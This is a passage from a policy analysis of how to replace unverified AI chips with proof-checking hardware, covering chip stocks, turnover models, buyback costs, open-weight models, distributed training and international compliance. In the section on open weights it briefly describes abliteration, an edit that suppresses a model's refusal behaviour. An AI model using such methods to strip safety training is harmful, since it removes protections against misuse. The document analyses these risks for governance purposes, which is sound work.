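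Complete coverage would also need constant upkeep. If somebody discovered a flaw like Sinkclose in the universal chip, and no update could fix it, every machine with that chip could run forbidden code, and the replacement would have to start again.

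## How much unverified AI hardware exists and how fast it wears out

By late 2025 the five largest AI chip designers had shipped about 20 million AI chips, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. Epoch AI is a research organisation that estimates chip sales from company accounts, analysts' reports and the press. About half the chips were Nvidia's, and all 20 million appear to be legacy hardware.

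Chips differ greatly in speed, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* also measures computing power in H100-equivalents. Google's TPU v7 can perform about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an Nvidia H100, so a million TPU v7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The table adds up the quarterly estimates in Epoch AI's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*.

| Year of sale | Chips | H100-equivalents | Price paid |
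|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 0.9 million | 0.3 million | $10 billion |
| 2023 | 2.3 million | 1.3 million | $32 billion |
| 2024 | 8.5 million | 5.3 million | $108 billion |
| 2025, mostly to October | 9.0 million | 11.2 million | $154 billion |
| Total | 20.7 million | 18.1 million | $304 billion |

Most of the estimates behind these totals could be wrong by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction, and the range for Huawei is wider. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) compares several estimates of how many Ascend chips Huawei would make in 2025. The US Commerce Department estimated 200,000, possibly because it counted only chips made entirely within China, while the research firm SemiAnalysis expected about 805,000. Anyone trying to find every chip would therefore start out unsure whether several hundred thousand of Huawei's chips from that year existed.

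The stock is also growing quickly. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimates that computing power grew by a factor of 2.6 over a year. At that rate, the 18 million H100-equivalents of late 2025 would have grown to about 47 million by late 2026. Broadcom, which makes TPUs for Google, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. That is more than Nvidia and Google together added in 2022 and 2023.

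### Who has the chips

Epoch AI estimates that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* attributes about 25% of all AI computing power sold since 2022 to Google alone. These companies rent out much of what they own, so OpenAI and Anthropic barely appear in the ownership figures.

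The chips are also concentrated by country. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72% of the computing power sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. According to press figures quoted in Chip Briefing's *Weekly*, Chinese companies had roughly 1.16 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips or computers they use abroad.

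This concentration would make the first part of a replacement fairly easy, since a rule obeyed by five companies would cover most of the stock. But the remaining 29% was about 5 million H100-equivalents in late 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* lists chips with a significant minority of the world's AI computing power under "Other", because it can't assign them to any large cloud company, leading AI developer or Chinese customer.

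### Graphics cards and phones

Epoch AI leaves gaming graphics cards out of its Nvidia figures, although some people use them for AI. People buy tens of millions of these cards a year. If 100 million cards in use each had a tenth of an H100's speed, they would add 10 million H100-equivalents. That is more than half the total for all the AI chips in the table, and there are also billions of phones.

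The AI models a device can run depend mainly on its memory, because a model's weights have to fit there. Developers often compress each weight to 4 bits, or half a byte, which makes the model somewhat less accurate. A model with a billion weights then takes up half a gigabyte.

| Device | Typical memory | Most weights that fit at 4 bits each |
|---|---|---|
| Server with eight H100s | 640 GB | 1,280 billion |
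| One H100 | 80 GB | 160 billion |
| High-end gaming card | 24 GB | 48 billion |
| Phone | 8 GB | 16 billion |

The practical limits are lower, since a model also needs memory for the text it is processing, and a phone needs memory for its other apps. Still, one server can hold a very large open-weight model, and a gaming card can hold a useful one.

A card with a fifth of an H100's speed would need about 160,000 years to perform 10^27 training operations, the total at which Aguirre would cap AI systems. Linking 160,000 such cards over home internet connections wouldn't cut that to a year, because the cards would spend most of their time waiting for data. Gaming cards and phones therefore hardly matter if the only danger is in training the largest models, but many of them may count as dangerous compute if the danger includes running a model that somebody else has trained.

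### How long AI chips last

An AI chip can keep running for years after it is no longer used to train the most advanced models. Epoch AI found that the median time from a leading chip's release to the last such model trained on it was 3.9 years, with a range of 2.3 to 4.5 years across designs. After that, owners use the chips for smaller jobs or sell them, and a sold chip is harder to trace than one in a large company's data centre.

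Companies assume slightly longer lives in their accounts. In 2025 Amazon cut the assumed life of some of its servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development, while Meta raised its figure from five years to five and a half. Companies spread a server's cost over this period but can keep using the server afterward. That year, a Google executive said that seven- and eight-year-old TPUs were still fully in use.

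Breakdowns take AI chips out of use slowly. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on about 16,000 H100s, faulty chips or chip memory interrupted the work 220 times in 54 days. If each fault had destroyed a chip, Meta would have lost about 9% of these chips a year, and at that rate it would take more than seven years to lose half. Technicians can clear many such faults with a restart or a repair, so the real losses were probably smaller.

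Electricity costs don't force owners to retire old chips either. An H100 draws about 700 watts, and cooling and other equipment roughly double that. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, running it for a year costs about $1,200, compared with a purchase price of around $25,000. Owners have a stronger reason to replace old chips when their data centre has no spare power, because newer chips do more computation with the same power. Nvidia's B200, from 2024, does about three times as much computation per watt as the A100, from 2020.

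A shortage of new chips also keeps old ones in use. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) reported in May that American AI companies couldn't get enough new chips. Sevilla (2026) found in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for AI output appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce it. Few owners will scrap a working chip in those conditions, and a replacement programme would compete for the same scarce supply.

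### A model of turnover

Suppose that from year 0 every new chip checks proofs. Let L₀ be the computing power of all the chips in use on that date, d the yearly rate at which owners retire them, and g the yearly growth rate of total computing power. With both rates constant and compounding continuously, after t years

legacy computing power = L₀ × e^(−dt)

total computing power = L₀ × e^(gt)

legacy share of the total = e^(−(d+g)t)

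The third line is the first divided by the second. If old chips have a half-life of five years, d = ln 2 / 5 ≈ 0.14, and if total computing power doubles every year, g = ln 2 ≈ 0.69. After five years, half the old computing power is still running. The total has doubled five times and is 32 times what it was, so the old chips make up 0.5/32, or about 1.6%, of the total.

Epoch AI's figures give a starting stock of 18.1 million H100-equivalents and a total that grows 2.6 times a year. No source gives a half-life for chips, so we assume 3.9 years, which is how long a typical design takes to leave the most advanced training. Chips probably disappear more slowly than that. After five years, 41% of the old computing power would remain, or about 7.4 million H100-equivalents. The total would be 119 times as large as at the start, so the old hardware would make up 0.35% of it.

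Growth of 2.6 times a year may not last. If it were 1.5 times from the start, the legacy share after five years would be 5.4%, but the legacy amount would still be 7.4 million, because it doesn't depend on g.

The date the rule takes effect (year 0) matters much more. If growth continued at 2.6 times a year, delaying the rule by one year, to late 2026, would increase the starting stock of legacy hardware from 18 million to about 47 million H100-equivalents. Ordinary retirement would take 5.4 years to bring it back down to 18 million.

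The model crudely assumes that owners retire the same fraction of chips every year, whatever the chips' age. About 62% of the computing power in the table arrived in 2025, and few chips that new would wear out soon, so the legacy stock would shrink more slowly at first than the model predicts. Later it might shrink faster, as old parts fail and nobody makes spares. But a few owners might keep chips in storage, where they would hardly wear.

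### Why the amount and the share lead to different answers

Under the coverage condition, the guarantee that Tegmark and Omohundro want depends on whether the remaining legacy hardware is enough to cause the harm, however small its share of the world's total. In the example, 7.4 million H100-equivalents remain after five years. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about 1.7 million at the end of 2025. One million would be enough for dozens of GPT-4-scale training runs at once.

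At the same rate of retirement, the legacy stock would take about 36 years to fall to 32,000 H100-equivalents, the most that any one group could safely run for a year under Aguirre's cap. The guarantee could hold sooner if the remaining chips were scattered among owners who couldn't combine them. If a single server with eight H100s could cause the harm, the wait would be about 82 years. Neither figure is a forecast, but waiting clearly helps little when the permitted amount is small. More efficient software would lengthen the wait by letting each surviving chip do more.

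A balance-of-power argument relies on defenders having far more computing power than attackers, so it depends on legacy hardware's share of the total. When that share is 0.35%, somebody who controlled all the legacy hardware would face defenders with nearly 290 times as much computing power. Li found that capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6 times in a year. After five years of such growth, the same old chips would make up about 0.02% of that capacity.

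Even if nobody retired a single chip (d = 0), legacy hardware would fall to 0.84% of the total after five years of growth at 2.6 times a year. Someone who trusts the balance of power therefore has little reason to pay for faster retirement, as long as new chips comply and production continues. But the guarantee requires taking the old chips out of use, which growth in the total doesn't do.

### Updating old chips

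The cheapest way to reduce the amount of unverified hardware would be to change the firmware on old chips. An AI chip contains small control processors that load and start programs. These processors run firmware signed by the manufacturer, and an update could make them check a proof about each program before starting it. Checking needn't be a serious obstacle, since Necula and Lee's workstation checked proofs about short programs in milliseconds in 1996, though proofs about a whole AI system would be far longer.

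An update can add a checker but not the protections that make it hard to avoid. Permanent circuitry controls which firmware the chip accepts, so a flaw in that circuitry lasts for the life of the chip. Owners can also decline the update. After installing it, they may be able to restore the earlier version, unless the chip has one-way fuses that record which versions are out of date.

Even with the new firmware, the server's ordinary processor may be able to write directly into the AI chip's memory. The processor could send a harmless program with a valid proof, wait for approval, and overwrite it with another. The H100 and later Nvidia chips have a mode that blocks the server's processor from accessing protected memory, and an update might build on that. The A100 has no equivalent. Nvidia has sold about a million A100s and A800s, the version it made for China, since the start of 2022.

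These weaknesses may be tolerable for the five big cloud companies. They have reputations and contracts to lose, and a firmware update would stop their customers and careless employees from running unproven code. Nvidia could encourage others to install the update by making its new software require it, much as Russell suggested for ordinary computers, though an attacker could keep the old software and firmware.

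### What a buyback would cost

Buyers paid an estimated $304 billion for the chips in the table, at prices such as $25,000 for an H100 and $37,000 for a B200. The total leaves out Amazon's oldest chips, for which Epoch AI gives no price, and counts Google's TPUs at the low price Google pays its supplier. It also leaves out servers, networks and buildings, some of which owners could reuse.

A government could instead pay owners enough to buy the same computing power again. A B200 provides about 2.5 H100-equivalents, at roughly $14,600 each. Replacing all 18.1 million H100-equivalents would therefore cost about $265 billion, assuming that proof-checking chips cost no more than B200s and that manufacturers could make enough of them. Either sum is well below the $1 trillion that Tegmark and Omohundro suggested survival might be worth.

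But the price rises quickly with delay. If the stock reached 47 million H100-equivalents in late 2026, and the additional ones cost the 2025 average of about $13,800 each, the whole stock would have originally cost around $700 billion. Gaming cards would add to that, and so would phones if a single phone could run a dangerous program.

A buyback would also appeal most to owners who pose the least risk, such as a university with ageing A100s. A group that wanted unchecked chips for an attack would refuse to sell. If the government raised its offer to persuade the last owners, others would learn to wait for a higher price. Announcing a generous price early could even increase the legacy stock, because firms would buy unchecked chips knowing that the government would later buy them.

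### Registration, surrender and electricity

A government can't tell which chips are missing unless they are registered, though registration alone doesn't take any out of use. Manufacturers know who first bought each chip and could supply serial numbers for most of the stock. Chips become harder to trace when they pass through resellers or an owner goes bankrupt. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence may be the closest thing to a live register, but it covers only about 100,000 processors, roughly half a percent of the AI chips sold by late 2025.

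With a register of chips, a government could order owners to surrender them by a certain date or prove that they had destroyed them. The order would work best on companies with large data centres, which are hard to hide. The government would probably still have to pay for the chips, since even law-abiding owners might otherwise report a $25,000 chip lost rather than give it up. Inspectors would also need to watch the chips being destroyed, because a photograph of a crushed circuit board doesn't show which chip was on it.

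Ending technical support would put pressure on businesses that need security fixes and new software. It would have little effect on an attacker with a working server, because the server can start without Nvidia's permission and run for years on the software it already has. Expiring licences would solve that problem only on chips that enforce them.

Cutting off electricity stops any chip, but someone has to know where the chip is. A utility company would notice a fleet of 32,000 H100s, which would draw about 45 megawatts with its cooling. Eight H100s would be harder to detect because they would draw only about 11 kilowatts, roughly as much as an electric car charging at home.

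## How open-weight models and more efficient software widen the problem

A hidden server is dangerous only if its owner has a dangerous program to run on it, and open-weight models make such programs easier to get. More efficient software also lets the same server do more every year, so the number of dangerous machines can rise even as owners scrap unverified chips.

### Why nobody can recall published weights

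A model's weights are an ordinary computer file. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot AI published on 4 November 2026, has about 3 trillion of them. Compressed to 4 bits each, they take up 1.5 terabytes, which fits on a hard drive sold for home use. Downloading them takes about 33 hours over a 100-megabit-per-second connection. Moonshot AI and the websites that host the file could delete their own copies, but not the ones other people have saved.

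The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers, so it can watch for misuse, ban users, improve the safeguards or withdraw the model. Publishing the weights permanently gives up all of these options, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* from Britain's AI Security Institute. A developer can still train a model to refuse harmful requests before release, but people who have the weights can often undo that training easily. One method, abliteration, finds the pattern of internal activity that goes with refusing and edits the weights to suppress it.

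A proof requirement on new chips wouldn't affect these saved copies, because older hardware would still run them, as server C did in the earlier example.

### What open models could do in late 2026

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how far open models lag behind closed ones by finding the first day a publicly available closed model had matched each open model's score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open models with 337 points, a score Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, had 368. The leading American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The true lags may be longer, since companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

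A model's general score may not reveal weaknesses in the abilities that matter most for safety. In July 2026, Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, scored 32.2% in a British and American test of hacking ability, while leading American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

The same month, AISI published results for GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. On 70 short hacking tasks, it did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it. AISI also had it attack a simulated company network. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. Nobody was defending the simulated network, so a real one would probably be harder to attack.

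*Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), compared the model's overall ability with that of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists several more measurements.

| Measured | Open model | Ability | Months behind | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Best available | General | About 3 | Epoch AI |
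| May 2026 | Best available | General | About 4 | Epoch AI |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 | CAISI |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 to 7 | AISI |
| October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 | Epoch AI |
| December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | About 3 | Raschka |

The tests differ too much to show whether the lag is growing or shrinking, but none of them puts it above seven months.

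Open-weight models can already write working attacks. Firefox's developers publish the source code of a security fix before users receive the update. Epoch AI's researchers gave such fixes to GLM-5.3, which turned them into attacks on six releases of the browser, at a cost of about $1,000 each, that would have needed only one click from the victim.

According to Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), Moonshot AI measured the model's ability to write working attacks and deliberately reduced it before publishing the weights. Even so, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that it performed about as well as a closed Anthropic model from June on three new simulated networks with stronger defences than the earlier ones. Neither model completed the hardest network. Anyone with the weights could also try to train the lost ability back in.

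### The machines that can run them

At 4 bits per weight, Kimi K3.1 Pro needs three servers with eight H100s each, or about $600,000 worth of chips. Ergo has about 1.1 trillion weights and would barely fit on one such server. An attacker can also rent chips instead of buying them. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on rented Nvidia chips without involving its developer, Z.ai. At advertised prices, a full attempt at AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with the closed models AISI used for comparison, $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a weaker open model.

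Less demanding models run on much cheaper machines. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that the best open models that could run on a single consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the most advanced models on several general measures. If that still holds, an open model running on a gaming card in late 2026 can match the best closed models of late 2025 on such tests, though it may not match them at real work. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that closed models tend to be more robust and more useful than open ones with similar scores.

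### Cheaper hardware and more efficient models

The cost of reaching a given score on an AI test has fallen about 13-fold a year, according to *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, a summary of research at Epoch AI by Roodman and Bye (2026). They looked for the cheapest model that could reach each score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents, a 725-fold drop.

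The cost of reaching a given score falls fastest when the score is new, by 75-fold a year at first and 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge extra for an ability nobody else offers until competitors catch up.

Other methods find much smaller price declines. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, built a price index from 3,208 models and found that quality-adjusted prices roughly halved in a year. The price buyers paid per completed task stopped falling, because newer models write out long chains of reasoning and use more computation. Zhu's index better reflects what ordinary customers pay. But an attacker can pick whichever model does the job most cheaply, and Roodman and Bye's method tracks that model's price.

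Neither figure measures how much more an old chip can do. A price can fall because companies accept smaller profits, because new chips do more computation per dollar, or because new models need less computation for the same result. Only the last helps someone with a fixed set of old chips. Cheaper new hardware wouldn't help an attacker if every new chip checked proofs.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, tried to separate the three causes. To reduce the effect of profits, they looked only at open models, which many companies compete to run for customers. Among the open models that offered the best value, the cost of a given score on the science questions fell 4.6-fold a year. Hardware costs fell by about 30% a year over the same period, so the part due to better models is

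4.6 × 0.7 ≈ 3.2

The rate on a mathematics test was almost the same. The estimate is uncertain, with a 90% confidence interval from 1.5 to 6.8 for the science questions, and it covers only April 2024 to November 2025. It is still the most useful rate here because it comes closest to measuring what software alone contributes.

### More copies on fewer chips

Let s be the share of legacy computing power still running after t years, and a the factor by which the computation needed for some ability falls each year. Compared with the start, the number of copies of a program with that ability that the surviving chips can run at once is multiplied by

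s × a^t

If half the legacy computing power survives for five years and a is 3, this comes to 0.5 × 3⁵, or about 120. The surviving chips can then run about 120 times as many copies as the full stock could at the start. At the two ends of Gundlach and colleagues' interval, the result is about 4 and about 7,000.

It is much more certain that the number of copies will grow than by how much. With a half-life of five years, legacy computing power shrinks by about 13% a year, so any efficiency gain above 15% a year makes the number of copies grow. Even if gains slowed sharply, with a at 3 for two years and 1.5 for the next three, the surviving chips could run about 15 times as many copies after five years.

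More efficient software also increases the number of dangerous machines. Suppose a harmful program now needs the computing power of eight H100s, so that only a server can run it at a useful speed. If software efficiency triples each year (a = 3), an equally capable program will need less than one H100 after two years. After four years it will need about a tenth of one, which is roughly what a gaming card provides. Tens of millions of gaming cards would then count as dangerous compute, provided the program also fit in their memory. If the trend continued for a few more years, phones could count too, which is Omohundro's worry.

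This also changes the long waits in the turnover model, where the permitted amount of legacy hardware was fixed. If that amount falls by two-thirds every year while the stock of legacy hardware shrinks by only 13%, retirement alone will never bring the stock down to the permitted level, and somebody will have to remove the chips deliberately.

### Linking machines over the internet

An attacker without a large server could combine many smaller machines in different places, which would also make their electricity use harder to notice.

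Training is the harder case because chips that train a model together normally share their adjustments after every step, and each set of adjustments is about as large as the model. For a model with 72 billion weights at two bytes each, that means sending 144 gigabytes, which takes more than three hours over a 100-megabit connection. Newer methods let each site train its own copy for many steps and then send only a compressed summary of the changes. If the summary is 100 times smaller, sending it takes about two minutes, and a site that does this every half hour spends about 6% of its time waiting.

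Prime Intellect, an American start-up, used this approach in late 2024 to train a model with 10 billion weights on up to 112 H100s across three continents. In May 2025 it released a model with 32 billion weights, made by further training an existing open model on volunteers' machines around the world. Covenant-72B, from March 2026, may be the largest known model trained from scratch this way. It has 72 billion weights and learned from about 1.1 trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. By the usual rule of thumb (six operations per weight per token), its training took about 5 × 10^23 operations, roughly 1/2,000 of Aguirre's cap of 10^27.

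Those runs used AI chips, not phones or home computers. Training typically needs about 16 bytes of memory per weight, so a site holding its own copy of a 72-billion-weight model needs more than a terabyte. Training across scattered sites therefore helps a group with several hidden servers much more than one with thousands of gaming cards.

Running a finished model needs far less communication than training one. Each machine holds a few of the model's layers, runs them and passes a small result to the next machine. In 2022 a research project called Petals ran a model with 176 billion weights on consumer graphics cards this way, at about one token per second. Kimi K3.1 Pro would need at least 63 gaming cards with 24 gigabytes of memory each. If passing a result from one card to the next took a twentieth of a second, each token would take about three seconds. That is too slow for conversation,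 but somebody planning an attack over several months might tolerate the delay, and the same cards could work on many requests at once.

### Memory and speed

The threefold yearly gain probably overstates what old chips can do, because the gain is in computation and many machines run out of memory first. Many recent models, including Kimi K3, are mixtures of experts, which use only a small part of their weights for each token. This saves much computation, but the machine must still store all the weights. Gundlach and colleagues count such designs as part of software progress, and found that many of the best-value models among the more capable open ones are mixtures of experts.

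Old chips are also slower at this work than their raw speed suggests. Producing a token requires reading the active weights from memory, and large models also need fast links between chips. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* includes an index that accounts for both. This index is the source of Li's finding that the capacity to run AI agents is growing faster than raw computing power, which means the newest chips have a larger lead than a count of operations would show.

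Speed matters most for long tasks. AISI allowed each model up to 100 million tokens for an attempt on its simulated network. A phone that produced 10 tokens a second would take 116 days to write that many. Much of the total is text the model reads, which takes less time than writing, but a phone would still be a poor tool for such an attack. But Epoch AI's finding about consumer graphics cards suggests that the memory needed for a given ability has been falling too, at least as far as general tests can measure ability.

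### Whether defenders stay ahead

If more efficient software cuts the computation needed for some ability to a third, defenders and users of legacy hardware can both run three times as many copies, so legacy hardware's share of the total stays the same. The balance-of-power argument therefore still holds, but a guarantee that depends on the absolute amount of legacy hardware gets weaker every year.

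Large fleets also keep an advantage in running the best models. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best available model on their tests rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because the best results took ever more computation. A group with a few old servers can cheaply run a model with last year's abilities, but it can't afford to run many copies of this year's best.

AISI treats the lag as time for defenders to prepare using stronger closed models. But a few months may be too short for operators who are slow to install fixes, and the Firefox attacks show that attackers can use a published fix to work out where to look. Open models also help defenders. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue,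 thinks the systems that stop one attack can prevent millions of others. Papadatos, a critic, replied that hospitals can't adapt as quickly as ransomware gangs, which can change tactics in a week.

Some dangers may appear only in models more capable than any published so far, in which case today's open models don't pose them on any hardware. But open models have caught up quickly so far. In spring 2026, two closed models made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. In July, AISI said it could not predict from its results whether open models would make the same jumps. By December, Kimi K3.1 Pro had matched Claude Mythos 5 on the three new networks. If companies keep publishing open models, a danger that depends on a fixed level of ability will probably reach them within a year of appearing in closed ones. Only a danger that depends on being ahead of everyone else,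 such as an AI that can outwit all the defenders' AIs, would stay limited to frontier models, because a model soon loses its lead to newer ones.

Companies may stop publishing open-weight models. Interconnects expected China's open-model developers to run short of money first, possibly before the end of 2026. Most of the yearly efficiency gain comes from new models that do the same work with less computation, and owners of old chips benefit only if they can get those models. If publication stopped, Kimi K3.1 Pro would still run on every machine that can run it now, but the number of machines that can run a model that capable would grow much more slowly.

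## Whether states and chipmakers would all comply

Many countries have servers that can run Kimi K3.1 Pro, and each government decides what its companies may build, buy and keep. A worldwide proof requirement would need all of those governments to enforce it. A government that didn't could let its companies sell unchecked chips abroad or rent them out over the internet.

### Protection equal to the smallest contribution

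Economists call something a public good if everyone benefits from it, whether or not they helped to pay for it. Usually the contributions add up, as when thousands of taxpayers fund a lighthouse. The economist Jack Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, also analysed goods whose total amount equals the smallest contribution. Imagine a low-lying island where each household builds the stretch of sea wall on its own land. The sea comes in over the lowest stretch, so if xᵢ is the height of household i's wall,

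protection = min(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)

With states in place of households, xᵢ is the share of state i's dangerous compute that is under the proof requirement. If 19 states replace every unchecked server and the twentieth replaces none, an attacker can use a server in the twentieth.

Hirshleifer was more hopeful than the island picture suggests, because he concluded that the weakest-link rule discourages free riding. When contributions add up, each person is tempted to let the others pay, because one share barely changes the total. But when a household's neighbours on the island have all built to full height, every metre it leaves off its own wall lowers its own protection by a metre. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested this on volunteers and found the least free riding under the weakest-link rule. A rich household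 may even gain by paying for a poor neighbour's wall. Similarly, the United States might pay to replace chips in a country that couldn't afford to, though this wouldn't help with a government that wanted to keep its old ones.

Under the same rule, a household has no reason to build anything if it expects one neighbour to build nothing. In Barbieri and Malueg's *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information*, each contributor knows only its own costs, and there are several stable outcomes, even the best of which is inefficient. Governments are in a similar position because none knows how much another would lose by giving up its unchecked chips.

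Suppose 20 states have dangerous compute and each is 95% likely to comply. If they decide independently, the chance that all comply is 0.95^20, or about 36%. Raising that to 95% would require each state to be 99.7% likely to comply.

Governments don't decide independently, however. They follow allies, face the same pressures and react to one another's refusals. If each of the 20 states is 95% likely to comply, the chance that all of them do could be anywhere from zero to 95%. It would be 95% if they always acted together, and zero if exactly one always held out, with each equally likely to be that one. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) expect that a coalition led by the United States and China could bring in nearly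 every other country. If they are right, the outcome depends mostly on what those two governments decide.

### Two states that don't trust each other

A state that keeps its unchecked chips saves the cost of replacing them and may also get ahead of its rivals in AI. Suppose two states, A and B, each gain safety worth 10, but only if both comply. Compliance costs each state 4, and a state that holds out alone gains a lead worth 3. Each cell of the table gives A's result and then B's.

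| | B complies | B holds out |
|---|---|---|
| A complies | 6, 6 | −4, 3 |
| A holds out | 3, −4 | 0, 0 |

If A is sure that B will comply, A does better by complying too, so an agreement between them is stable. If A is sure that B will hold out, complying costs A 4 and achieves nothing. Let p be the chance, in A's estimate, that B complies. Then A complies if

6p − 4(1 − p) > 3p

which means p > 4/7, or about 57%. Both states prefer the agreement to a race, but it collapses if each thinks the other is even 45% likely to hold out. With 20 states, each must be 57% sure that all 19 others will comply, which takes about 97% confidence in every one of them if their decisions are independent.

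If the lead were valuable enough, for example if it were worth 8, A would hold out even when certain that B would comply. Penalties can offset this incentive. If B has a 50% chance of catching A and can impose sanctions that lower A's payoff by 10, A's expected payoff from holding out is 8 − 0.5 × 10 = 3, the same as in the table.

Nobody knows the real values, and governments probably disagree about them. A government that fears human extinction would value safety far above 10. One that thinks the danger is imaginary might value it below 4, and would then refuse to comply whatever the others did. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that in mid-2025 neither the United States nor China was worried enough about superintelligence to stop developing AI.

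### China's own chips

China could refuse more effectively than most countries because it has its own chip industry. The lowest estimate for 2025, from the US Commerce Department, is 200,000 Huawei Ascend chips. If each had half the speed of an H100, even that many would equal 100,000 H100s, about three times what one group could safely hold under Aguirre's cap. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading chip, the Ascend 910C, in 2026. That is still far fewer than Broadcom alone supplies to Google.

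China's factories lag mainly because the Dutch government doesn't let ASML sell them its most advanced machines, which print circuit patterns on chips with extreme ultraviolet light. SMIC, which makes Huawei's chips, uses an older kind of machine and has to expose each chip more times, so it makes fewer good chips at a higher cost. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype of an extreme ultraviolet machine, but it had not yet made a working chip. The government was aiming for it to do so in 2028, while people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

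A proof requirement that relied on Nvidia, TSMC and ASML would reach most of the world's new chips, but not China's, and the share it missed could grow as Chinese factories improved. American export controls slow those factories down, but they also give China a strong reason to build a chip industry that depends on no foreign supplier. Rules written into American designs would not apply to chips from that industry.

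China might also refuse to buy proof-checking chips from abroad. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip designed to comply with US export rules. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors and argued that no chip should have a built-in kill switch.

A proof-checking chip would be even harder to defend against this suspicion, since its purpose is to stop its owner from running certain programs. Chinese engineers could study the published design and its proof, but they couldn't be sure that the chips they received matched it. If China made its own proof-checking chips, the United States would have the same doubts about Chinese factories, and taking apart a sample of the chips would probably reveal cheating only if it were widespread.

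### Smuggled chips

On 3 December 2026 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told the US Senate Banking Committee that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. He had never acknowledged this before, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Huang maintained Nvidia had followed the export rules. If so, a chipmaker can obey the law and still lose control of its chips after the sale.

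In his opening statement, the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, also described a way around the rules without smuggling. He cited reports that Chinese developers use American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand over the internet (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

Proof-checking chips would partly solve the problems of smuggling and remote access. A chip that refuses unproven programs in Texas would also refuse them if it were smuggled to Shenzhen, and it would apply the same check to programs sent by a user thousands of kilometres away. Smugglers would gain only if the buyer could disable the check, which a government laboratory might be able to do.

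Smuggling would do more damage through old chips. As some countries replaced their old hardware, many cheap second-hand chips would reach the market, and countries that had refused the rule would be eager to buy them. Under the MIRI draft, broken and surplus chips would count as working ones until inspectors certified that they had been destroyed.

### Location checks in Congress

The Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025, would require a way to tell whether exported AI chips have gone to unauthorized locations. The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed it in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements untested and possibly infeasible, according to Newsroom America.

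That month the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version that gives the Commerce Department up to a year after the bill becomes law to impose the requirement. The department could choose timed location signals or only occasional audits. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the audits need only be periodic. An owner who knew when the auditors were coming could move chips in or out beforehand, which is why nuclear inspectors sometimes arrive with little warning.

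The bill's prospects improved after the scandal over Huang's links to a former executive at one of Nvidia's customers. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) suggests the president may have to bargain. On the day of Huang's testimony, Scott agreed to attach three export-control bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that his was the last approval congressional leaders needed. The main bill of the three, the AI Overwatch Act, would bar sales of chips like Nvidia's Blackwell to China for at least 18 months. The Chip Security Act is probably another, since it was among three chip bills the Senate was considering in November. As of 4 December, Congress had not released the final text.

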